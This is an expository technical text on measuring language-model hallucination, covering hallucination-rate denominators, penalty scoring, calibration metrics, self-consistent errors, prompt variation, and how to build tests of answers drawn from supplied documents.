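A model that abstains on every question has an index of 0. That would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original test, in November 2025, because only three scored above 0. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation but point out that no real model came close to abstaining on everything. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. The result can also be read as a criticism of the other 33 models, which, at a penalty of 1, lost at least as many points for wrong answers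 as they gained for correct ones.

The index ranked the leading models differently than accuracy did. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but a lower hallucination rate, 48%, and the best index score, 4.8.

### Three denominators for the same errors

The same errors can look very different depending on the denominator. Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions, and no answer is partially correct.

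| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong | 490 | 220 |
| Abstained | 110 | 620 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 49% | 22% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted answers | 55% | 58% |
| Wrong answers as a share of non-correct responses | 82% | 26% |
| Average score, *L* = 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Average score, *L* = 1 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Average score, *L* = 3 | −1.07 | −0.50 |
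| Average score, *L* = 9 | −4.01 | −1.82 |

These numbers are realistic. Model A resembles GPT-5 in the original AA-Omniscience results, and model B resembles Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate.

B's answers are slightly more likely to be wrong than A's, at 58% against 55%, but someone who reads that A hallucinates 82% of the time and B 26% will probably conclude that B's answers are more trustworthy. B does less harm because it gives far fewer answers. Abstentions made up 620 of B's 840 non-correct responses, compared with 110 of A's 600.

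Each denominator suits a different purpose. A company estimating how many false statements its customers will see needs wrong answers as a share of all questions. A customer deciding whether to believe an answer needs wrong answers as a share of attempted questions, though this means comparing models on different questions, since they don't all attempt the same ones. A researcher studying abstention can use wrong answers as a share of non-correct responses, which describes how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer.

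Reports sometimes give the wrong denominator for a hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate as the share of all answers that are wrong. But it gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of all answers because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to 88% of that 46%, or about 40% of all questions.

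### How learning can raise the hallucination rate

A model's hallucination rate can rise after it learns more facts, even if it makes no additional errors. Suppose further training teaches model B the answers to 300 of the 620 questions on which it abstained. It now has 460 correct answers, 220 wrong ones and 320 abstentions. It still answers 22% of all questions incorrectly, and wrong answers fall from 58% to 32% of attempted answers. But as a share of non-correct responses, which include abstentions, wrong answers rise from 26% (220 of 840) to 41% (220 of 540).

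The rate can also fall because a model has become worse. If B can no longer recall 100 of its 160 correct answers and abstains on those questions instead, its hallucination rate drops from 26% to 23%. This makes the rate risky to use alone when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, since training often changes how much the model can recall.

How the rate changes depends on which questions the model learns to answer. If B learned the answers to 110 questions it had been getting wrong, the rate would fall to 110 in 730, or 15%.

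This denominator still has an advantage, because it makes the hallucination rate less dependent than accuracy on how many easy questions a benchmark contains. Adding 1,000 easy questions that both models answer correctly would halve the share of all questions that each model gets wrong, even though the models had not changed. Their hallucination rates would stay at 82% and 26%.

### Version 1.1 and the results from late 2026

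Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of its AA-Omniscience benchmark in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm cut the benchmark from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result, and the firm warns against comparing scores across the two versions. The Omniscience Index is now called the Net Score, with the same penalty of 1.

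In August, before the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) also replaced this benchmark's grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna and changed the graders of two other benchmarks. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index, the firm's overall ranking, changed by less than a point, although one rose by 2.7 points.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* includes public questions that a tester can use to evaluate an in-house model. Across 86 models, it reports a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. That agreement may weaken if developers start training on the public questions.

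OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, whichever of the three denominators is used, in results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September, before version 1.1. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, the hallucination rate was 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher, so it had fewer non-correct responses and a smaller share of them were wrong. The number of wrong answers must therefore have fallen by more than 40%.

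On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answers wrongly, about 12%. These wrong answers make up about 57% of the questions it does not answer correctly (21% of the total), and that proportion is its hallucination rate. The lowest rates on the same leaderboard are 4% for two Gemini 4 models and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Fable's rate is high partly because there are so few questions it does not answer correctly.

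Whether Fable is the best choice still depends on the penalty. Its average score would be about 0.43 at a penalty of 3 and about −0.29 at a penalty of 9. At 9, a model that always abstained would score higher, and so would a model with a 4% hallucination rate and an accuracy of only 15%. These scores come from applying higher penalties to answers that Fable gave under the benchmark's usual instructions. It might abstain more, and score higher, if the prompt stated the penalty.

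The figures for Google's Gemini 4 models are easy to confuse because they depend on the reasoning setting:

| Model | Reasoning setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |

The two 4% figures come from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) states that high was the top setting available for Argon at its launch. The 11% appears in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, which describes a rise from 4%. The article also gives Carbon an Intelligence Index score of 59, the score Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists for high reasoning. The rise is therefore from Argon to Carbon, both at high reasoning. The headline of Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026), published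 two weeks later, doesn't specify a setting, but the number fits Carbon at medium. Without the counts, it is unclear how much of the gap between Carbon's two settings comes from additional wrong answers and how much from additional correct ones, which shrink the denominator.

In its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, rather than using the net score. Including a measure of hallucination in a main ranking is close to what Kalai and colleagues want, but this formula can lower a model's score when it learns more answers. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 30 questions that it now declines, or 1% of the test. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% to 60%, even though it made no new errors. The combined contribution to the Intelligence Index would fall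 from 10.04 points to 10.00, while the net score would rise from 67 to 68.

### What to report

A report should give each model's counts of correct answers, partially correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, along with the total. Readers can calculate every rate in this section from those counts, but they can't recover the counts from a hallucination rate alone. If the report includes a rate, it should also state the denominator in words, the benchmark version and the model's reasoning setting.

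The report should also give scores at several penalties, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9, beside the score of 0 that a model would get by always abstaining. For two models, it helps to add the penalty at which their scores are equal:

*L* = (difference in correct answers) / (difference in wrong answers)

Models A and B tie at a penalty of 240/270, or about 0.89. A is better below that penalty and B above it. If one model has both more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, it is better at every penalty, so the tester does not need to choose a penalty.

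A tester can apply several penalties to one set of answers without running the model again, but this shows only how good those answers are for users with different needs. To find out whether a model can adjust its answers to the penalty, the tester has to ask the questions again with each penalty in the prompt. Testers should report the two kinds of score separately, since the same model can score very differently on them, as Grok 4 did.

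High penalties also increase the effect of the grader's mistakes. If the grader marks a correct answer wrong, the score for that question falls by 2 points at a penalty of 1 and by 10 points at a penalty of 9. If this happens on 1% of the questions, the average score falls by 0.02 and 0.10, respectively. Before relying on a small difference in scores at a high penalty, the tester should have people recheck a sample of the answers the grader marked wrong.

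## Testing whether confidence and consistency track the truth

When scoring deducts points for wrong answers, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above the break-even threshold. To follow that rule, the model or its operator needs an estimate of that chance for each question. This estimate is the model's confidence, and it is useful only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

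### Three ways to obtain confidence

The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to judge its own answer, for example by giving a percentage. But the model generates that number like any other text, so it may not match how often the model is right. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) had language models label answers "correct", "incorrect" or "I am not sure", and converted the labels to scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. On arithmetic word problems that Gemini 1.0 Pro had answered, the best of these judges had an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. Gemini 1.0 Pro is an old model, and newer ones may judge answers better.

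A second source is the wording of the answer, such as "probably" or "I believe". Ordinary users see this wording, but they don't all interpret it the same way. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong et al., 2026) therefore measures both how confident an answer sounds on average and how much its readers disagree about that. Three small language models stood in for the readers, each rating every answer three times. Wording also doesn't show doubt that the model leaves unstated, and telling the model to hedge only partly fixes this. Yeh and colleagues got better calibration by measuring confidence separately and then rewriting the answer with hedges that match it.

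The third way is to ask the same question several times, with a temperature above zero so that the answers can vary, and use the share that agree as the confidence. This doesn't require access to the model's internals or asking the model to rate its own confidence. But it takes several times as much computation, and it assigns full confidence to a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Scoring the confidence

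A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = E[ |E(*Y* | *p*) − *p*| ]

Here *p* is the confidence, *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E means an average. In practice, the tester sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

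The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *Y*)² over all answers. A perfect score is zero, and a confident error raises the score far more than a hesitant one.

A third measure is how the error rate changes when the model answers only the questions on which it is most confident. The tester ranks the answers by confidence and plots the error rate on the answered questions against the share of questions answered. On a good curve, the error rate falls steadily as the model declines more questions.

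Suppose models C and D each answer ten questions, five with 80% confidence and five with 40%. Both get six right, but D makes most of its mistakes at 80% confidence.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 80% confidence | 4 right, 1 wrong | 2 right, 3 wrong |
| Answers at 40% confidence | 2 right, 3 wrong | 4 right, 1 wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 60% |
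| Calibration error | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Error rate when answering all ten | 40% | 40% |
| Error rate when answering the five most confident | 20% | 60% |

C's Brier score is (4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.20. D's calibration error is 0.40 because its confidence is 40 points too high in one group and 40 points too low in the other. These errors cancel in the average, so comparing average confidence with accuracy would not reveal them. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, the threshold is 75%, so both models should answer only the first five questions. C would then average 0.1 points over the ten questions, and D would average −0.7.

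Calibration error can also be misleading on its own. A model that answered 60% of questions correctly and gave every answer 60% confidence would have a calibration error of 0, but its confidence wouldn't help in choosing which questions to decline. Its Brier score would be 0.24, worse than C's and better than D's. A model with accuracy *a* can get a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*) by always stating *a* as its confidence, so a higher score means its stated confidence is worse than that constant.

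The curve is the easiest of the three to turn into a decision. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered 28% of NQ-Open questions correctly, but 63% of those where the best agreement-based score was above 0.6. Testers should report a figure like 63% with the share of questions that passed the cut-off. They should also choose the cut-off on one set of questions and report the results on another.

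### Semantic entropy and its blind spot

Simple agreement has the same weakness as exact match, since "Brno" and "Brünn" would count as different answers. *Semantic entropy* avoids this by comparing meanings:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, usually according to an entailment model.
3. Calculate the spread across the groups, where *P*(*C*) is the share of answers in group *C*:

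SE = −Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*)

The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups. For four answers to the question of where Gödel was born, ideal grouping would give these scores:

| Four answers | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Brno, Brünn, Brno, Brno | 4 | 0 |
| Brno, Brno, Brno, Vienna | 3, 1 | 0.56 |
| Brno, Vienna, Prague, Graz | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 |
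| Vienna, Vienna, Vienna, Vienna | 4 | 0 |

The last row has the same score as the first, although every answer in it is wrong. Grouping can also overstate uncertainty when answers differ only in detail, because a strict entailment model would separate "Brno, Austria-Hungary" from "Brno".

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the blind spot matters. They took a model's main answer to each question, sampled 15 more, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. On questions from TriviaQA and the science test SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting errors where the answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. A result near or below 0.5 follows almost directly from the definition, because a self-consistent error has no spread and correct answers can only have the same entropy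 or more.

Asking the model whether its answer was true did somewhat better on these errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75. A stated judgment can therefore add something to repeated sampling, even if it is weak by itself. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so the errors that remained were harder to catch.

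A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the answering model's internal activations, and adding a second model's activations raised its AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. A tester without access to activations could ask a model from another family the same questions and look for disagreements, but Tan and colleagues did not test this simpler method.

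When a model reasons before answering, its remaining errors may also be more likely to repeat. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models, without changing the models, and sampled eight answers per problem. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8B model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, but the pattern held in all nine comparisons limited to problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. The tests covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the effect on short factual answers is unknown.

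### How common repeated errors are

Darshan, A and colleagues counted repeated errors in factual question answering in *The Detectability Gap* (2026). They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which write one token at a time, and LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, diffusion models that refine a whole passage over many steps. The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA. Each model answered each question three times, and a question counted as hallucinated if none of the three answers contained an accepted name for the right answer. The error was "Ghost" if at least two of the answers agreed and "Flickering" otherwise. LLaDA made a Ghost error when it named baseball all three times as the sport of the footballer Masahito Noto.

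The share of hallucinated questions with a repeated error depended on the model and on what counted as the same answer. The ranges cover the three datasets:

| Model | Answers match if they share enough words | Answers match if each implies the other |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% | 23–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% | 37–56% |
| Dream 7B | 16–30% | 7–20% |

Even by the stricter rule, checking only for disagreement among repeated answers would miss a large share of most models' errors. Whether an error repeats also depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both hallucinated on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its answer while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. Asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* all three times and Dream gave three different wrong answers. Repeated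 runs of one model therefore cannot show which of another model's errors are stable.

Disagreement between answers detected Flickering errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but Ghost errors with an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.55. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is circular, because agreement also defined the two groups. They therefore measured how much the full responses differed in meaning, without using the original grouping. Ghost errors were still harder to detect for every model and dataset, but the AUROC gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.26.

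Faulty grading might have created some of these repeated errors, since a model that always gives a correct name missing from the reference list would look consistently wrong. Darshan and colleagues regraded LLaDA's repeated errors by meaning and overturned only 4 of 387 on TriviaQA, 2 of 404 on HotpotQA and 0 of 423 on PopQA. The regrading was automatic and strict, requiring the answer and the reference to imply each other, but a generous count of possible grading mistakes still reached only 11, 7 and 1. Almost all of the repeated errors were therefore wrong answers rather than products of string matching.

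The other labels are less certain. In one of Llama's "repeated hallucinations", the model said three times that it could not determine the answer, which is a consistent abstention. Such cases were rare for LLaDA and Dream, at no more than 2.2% of the hallucinated questions the two were compared on, but they could inflate the figures for Llama. One of Llama's varying errors included the answer "Fenn St. Secondary Modern", which is apparently the same place as the reference answer, "Fenn Street School".

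LLaDA's internal confidence was no help in identifying its errors on TriviaQA. It averaged 0.951 for correct answers and 0.950 for wrong ones, with a calibration error of 0.52.

### When the wording changes

Repeating one prompt shows only how stable the answer is for that prompt. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 models on eight benchmarks with several versions of each prompt. It uses the term *prompt multiplicity* for cases in which different versions give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. For example, if a new version turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although 100 answers have changed.

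On Med-HALT, a medical test, Llama 2 13B Chat was right about 35% of the time under every version, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but its answer changed at least once on about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but its answer changed on only 31%. A question is counted if any two versions produce different answers, so these percentages tend to rise as a tester adds versions. The probability that two randomly chosen versions produce the same answer is a fairer measure for comparing studies.

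Ganesh and colleagues call a question steady if that probability is at least 80%. They group questions as steadily right, steadily wrong or random. The random group includes questions the model happened to get right under the standard prompt. On Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, accuracy was 25–30%, but models were steadily right on only 15–20% of the questions. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, were steady, while Med-HALT had many more random errors.

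In one Med-HALT question about a pregnant patient, two Llama 3 models wrongly chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, under the standard prompt. When the researchers shuffled the options, one model changed its answer and the other did not. An uncertainty score could flag the first model's error, but catching the second model's error requires outside evidence. Across three benchmarks, the scores of four common hallucination detectors differed significantly between steady and unsteady answers in 11 of 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only 6.

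Only some of the prompt changes were rewordings. Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options for Med-HALT and the sample questions in the prompt for TruthfulQA. For Wiki-FACTOR, a test built from Wikipedia, a model paraphrased the text, and nobody checked that the meaning stayed the same. The largest models' answers changed on roughly 35–50% of the Wiki-FACTOR questions. All the tests were multiple choice, so the figures may not apply to free-form answers.

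### When the day changes

A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on different days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks leading AI models the same questions every day. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists consistency, both over time and across different ways of asking a question, as one of five criteria. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results, which cover ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact staff annotated repeated responses to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

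Many of the answers were reliable, and Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer. A consistency check would miss other faults, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every day. For example, several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

Asking a question once a day cannot show why the answer changed. The company may have updated the model, a web search may have returned different pages, or the model's answers may vary from one run to the next. The right answer may also have changed, as it can for benefit rates or voting rules. A tester who asks each question several times a day can at least separate variation between runs from a change between days.

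### Running the test

Three repeats are enough to estimate how common repeated errors are across many questions, but not to label a single question reliably. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time, all three repeats will give that answer in 51% of cases, all ten in 11% and all fifteen in 4%. When Darshan and colleagues compared labels from three and eighteen samples on a small set of questions, the labels agreed for only about 79% of the hallucinated ones.

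A reasonable design is to write five versions of each question and ask each version five times, for 25 answers per question. If that is too many to collect for every question, using the full design on a random few hundred is better than running two or three repeats on all of them. With only one answer per version, a difference between answers could come from the wording or from chance. If answers agree within each version but differ between versions, the wording is responsible.

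A person should check that every version of a question has the same correct answer. "What was Kurt Gödel's birthplace?" and "In which city was Kurt Gödel born?" can both be answered with "Brno", but "In which country was Kurt Gödel born?" is a different question. All the models should get the same versions, each in a new conversation.

Everything else should stay fixed: the exact model version, temperature, reasoning setting, system instructions, length limit and grader. If the model answers from retrieved documents, the tester should first supply the same documents every time, then run a new search each time as a separate test. Ganesh and colleagues found that paraphrasing a question could change which documents a search returned, which made some answers less stable. The rule for grouping answers also has to stay the same, and people should check a sample of the groups. When Darshan and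 colleagues switched from grouping answers by shared words to grouping them by mutual implication, 15–47% of hallucinated questions moved between the two types of error.

With 25 answers, the 80% standard that Ganesh and colleagues use means that at least 23 must have the same meaning. The tester can then sort the questions into four groups, keeping steady abstentions separate. Here is an invented result for 1,000 questions before and after fine-tuning:

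| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily correct | 400 | 500 |
| Steadily wrong | 100 | 200 |
| Steadily abstaining | 100 | 100 |
| Unsteady (half of answers right, half wrong) | 400 | 200 |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Average error rate | 30% | 30% |

Accuracy and the error rate are unchanged, but the model now repeats the same mistake on twice as many questions. A safeguard that relies on disagreement between answers would therefore catch fewer of its errors. The report should include the average shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions within the unsteady group, along with calibration error, the Brier score and the curve of error against questions answered. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions, as Althoubi does, because 25 answers to the same question are not independent.

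Human checking is most useful for questions where a model consistently gives the same answer and that answer is marked wrong. Repeated sampling cannot flag these errors, and when a model gives the same "wrong" answer 25 times, the reference answer may itself be mistaken.

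## Building a test of answers drawn from supplied documents

A model that answers a question correctly 25 times out of 25 may be finding the answer in a supplied document or remembering it from training. The difference matters when the document is private or newer than the training data, because the model's memory will then lack the answer or be out of date. Memory can also account for a large part of a score. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of questions about long documents, models averaged 73% accuracy with the document and 31% without it. Without it, they could still give the widely known date of 2030 for a set of malaria targets, but not the number of obstacles listed in one document.

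Asking each question again without its document identifies the questions a model can answer from memory. To find out whether the model uses its memory or the document when it has both, the tester has to change the document.

### One question, five conditions

Suppose the question is again where Kurt Gödel was born, and the passage is "Kurt Gödel was born in Brno in 1906. His father managed a textile factory, and in 1924 Gödel moved to Vienna to study." The prompt includes an instruction to use only the supplied text and to abstain if the answer isn't there. The version with no document needs a different instruction.

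| Condition | What the model receives | Success | What other responses reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | The question alone | "Brno" or "I don't know" | A wrong city is a guess. "Brno" means the model doesn't need the passage. |
| Right document | The passage | "Brno" | Abstaining is too cautious. A wrong city is a misreading. |
| Answer removed | The passage without "in Brno" | Abstaining | "Brno" probably comes from memory. "Vienna" is a guess from the text. |
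| Fact altered | The passage with "Olomouc" for "Brno" | "Olomouc", if the test requires following the document | "Brno" suggests that memory outweighed the text. |
| Right document among irrelevant ones | The passage and four about other logicians | "Brno" | Another logician's birthplace means the model used the wrong passage. |

Three invented models might respond like this:

| Condition | Model E | Model F | Model G |
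|---|---|---|---|
| No document | Brno | Brno | I don't know |
| Right document | Brno | Brno | Brno |
| Answer removed | Not in the text | Brno | Vienna |
| Fact altered | Olomouc | Brno | Olomouc |
| Right document among irrelevant ones | Brno | Brno | Warsaw |

All three models score equally well when given the right document. Model E has learned the answer but doesn't give it when the document omits or contradicts it. Model F gives the same answer whichever document it receives, so its correct answers are no evidence that it uses the document. Model G uses the document, but it gives the only city mentioned when the birthplace is missing, and it confuses Gödel with Alfred Tarski, who was born in Warsaw.

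One question proves little, because the model's answer may be luck. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which altered the clues in linguistics puzzles, also cautions that an answer incompatible with the altered text may come from a memorized solution or a guess based on familiar patterns. Altering the text therefore shows when the model did not use it, but not what the model used instead.

### Scoring the conditions together

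Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built a benchmark called PFaithBench from pairs of passages, one with the key information and one without. Their strictest score counts a question only if the model gets both halves right:

strict score = *P*(correct with the answer present, and abstains with it removed)

The test also measures *leakage*, the share of questions that a model answers correctly after the answer is removed from the passage. Every model showed some leakage despite instructions to rely only on the passage, and in most model families the larger models leaked more.

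The strict score can reverse a ranking. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3.6-27B was correct on 78.5% of questions with the right passage, abstained on 72.2% with the answer removed, and did both on 55.2%, which is its strict score. With reasoning on, it was correct on 81.4% but abstained on only 43.4%, and its strict score fell to 33.8%. The reasoning mode would have scored higher on a test with only the right passages. The effect of reasoning differs between models, and the strict score of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 52.5% to 64.4% with reasoning on.

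A test's difficulty also seems to depend on how the tester removes the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B three true but off-topic passages, and the model abstained in all 147 runs. With no documents and permission to use its own knowledge, it was right in 83.7% of runs. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) used passages that ranked highly in a search but lacked the answer. Three small models, again including Llama 3.1 8B, answered at most 1% of these questions when the prompt told them to abstain if the text was insufficient. On PFaithBench, where the passage is almost unchanged and lacks only the key information, Llama 3.1 8B answered 48.7% of the questions. The prompts and questions differed, but a passage with one fact missing is probably a much harder test than a passage about something else.

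Irrelevant passages alongside the right one did little harm in Setiawan's test. Replacing two of five passages with irrelevant ones lowered exact match from 56.9% to 54.9% of the questions that the models answered. Outdated passages may be worse. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model answered 19 of 100 questions correctly with no documents and 37 with a full history of stored facts, many of which later entries had replaced. It answered 97 correctly when given only the statement it needed. The prompts were not identical, but the model could evidently read the statement when it did not have to find it first.

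The tester should supply the documents directly in all five conditions, so that search failures do not affect the results. Fasolino's model was right in 77.6% of runs when given the passages his search returned, less often than with no documents. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's team from memory, but it abstained when the search missed the relevant passage.

### Choosing sources and writing questions

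The sources should resemble the documents the system will handle, including their tables and images. Hildebrand and colleagues wrote the 93 questions of FATHOMS-RAG by hand from eight papers on artificial intelligence. They sorted the questions by whether the evidence was in text, in tables, in images, in a mixture of these, or across several papers.

This sorting helps locate failures. One of the tested systems kept only the text of each paper, so the answers to image questions never reached the model. Depending on the model, that system still gave wrong or incomplete answers to 36% to 86% of the image questions instead of abstaining. In a second system, which converted images and tables to text, Llama 3.3 70B's rate of such answers to image questions fell from 64% to 14%. But that system also used labels attached to each question to find the relevant paper, so the conversion may not explain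 the whole drop.

Judging from the published rates, only 10 questions draw on several papers, so one answer changes the score on those questions by 10 percentage points. Hildebrand and colleagues do not report testing systems without the documents or with deliberately unanswerable questions, and both the papers and the answers are public. FATHOMS-RAG can compare whole systems, but it cannot show whether a model found an answer in the supplied documents or remembered it from training.

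Invented documents make that separation easier. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten versions of every article with invented names, dates and numbers. All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the invented versions for reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details. Only 1–3% of their wrong answers to reasoning questions repeated the real-world fact. Familiar names therefore seem to help a model reason about a passage even when it does not recall the answer. A test that uses only invented documents may slightly underestimate how well a model reads ordinary ones.

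Each question should have one answer that is hard to guess, preferably a name, date or number. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models of the time answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the documents did not contain enough information. The test allowed models to use what they already knew, which explains much of this, but some questions were easy to guess, such as yes-or-no questions or a choice between two bands.

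Facts that change over time need a label. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the most consistent sign that a passage would fail to change a model's answer was that the fact was changeable or disputed. If one set of questions contains more of these facts than another, models tested on it will appear to rely less on documents.

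### Having people check the items

Before using an item, someone has to confirm that the passage contains enough information to answer the question. Joren and colleagues call a passage sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer matches the stored reference. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

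Checkers who already know the answer can easily overlook information missing from the passage, so they should mark the words that support the answer. A language model can do the first check. In Joren and colleagues' test, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. *S2G-RAG* (2026) instructs its language-model checker to reject an insufficient passage even if the model could answer the question without it.

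Items written by a model need more checking. For MemoReason, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the question-answer pairs, and 15 people reviewed them. Almost half of the pairs needed changes, and the work took about two hours per document.

*Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) reports a lower but still substantial fault rate. LLaMA-70B-Instruct hallucinated in 19.7% of its answers (1,090 of 5,543), although 98.8% received the top rating for plausibility. The model wrote both the question and the answer from a textbook paragraph and a template, so these figures do not describe its answers to questions set by others. Medically trained annotators identified hallucinations by comparing each question-answer pair with the paragraph.

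The 98.8% "plausibility" figure is the share of pairs that scored 5 out of 5 for relevance to general medical practice. A question on a suitable subject can score 5 even if its answer is false, so the figure does not show that the false answers looked convincing.

The study also defines hallucination broadly, counting irrelevant content and failures to follow instructions as well as false statements. Annotators objected to 43% of the list questions and 32% of the multiple-choice questions, but only 10–13% of the questions in each of the other formats. List and multiple-choice questions need wrong options as well as correct ones, so some of the objections may have been to poor options rather than invented facts.

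Test builders can best use the 19.7% figure to estimate the share of machine-written items that people would have to repair or discard. It does not measure how often the model answers a set question wrongly when given the right page. In a second experiment, eight models answered the questions and clinicians ranked the results, but neither experiment compared answers to the same question with and without the paragraph. Human checking in the first experiment cost about $0.68 per item.

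### Making unanswerable and altered items

The most informative unanswerable item is an answerable one with its key fact removed. For three of PFaithBench's four sets, Zhang and colleagues had a language model remove or blur that fact, and two postgraduate students checked the results. Of 1,000 ordinary questions that required only one fact, 762 passed. Of another 1,000 that came with both a true and an altered passage, 791 passed and were used in two of the sets. The check therefore eliminated more than a fifth of each group.

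Unanswerable items should also come from the same sources as answerable ones. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answerable questions that required several facts and unanswerable questions that required only one. The model apparently learned to decide whether to answer based on the type of question. On a test with the same pairing, it would have scored 82% on the answerable questions and 99% on the unanswerable ones. When the answerable questions required one fact and the unanswerable ones required several, it abstained on 62% of the answerable questions and answered 63% of the unanswerable ones.

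In an altered item, the new fact has to replace every mention of the old one, including mentions under another name. Changing "Brno" to "Olomouc" but leaving "Brünn", the German name for Brno, in the next sentence would keep the old answer in the passage. Setiawan's program could make a clean swap for only 532 of 1,000 questions. Even with the right passages, the models did better on these 532 questions than on the other 468, so a fair comparison between conditions uses only questions that appear in all of them. In a check of 200 swaps, 13% were broken, usually because the new word named the wrong kind of thing.

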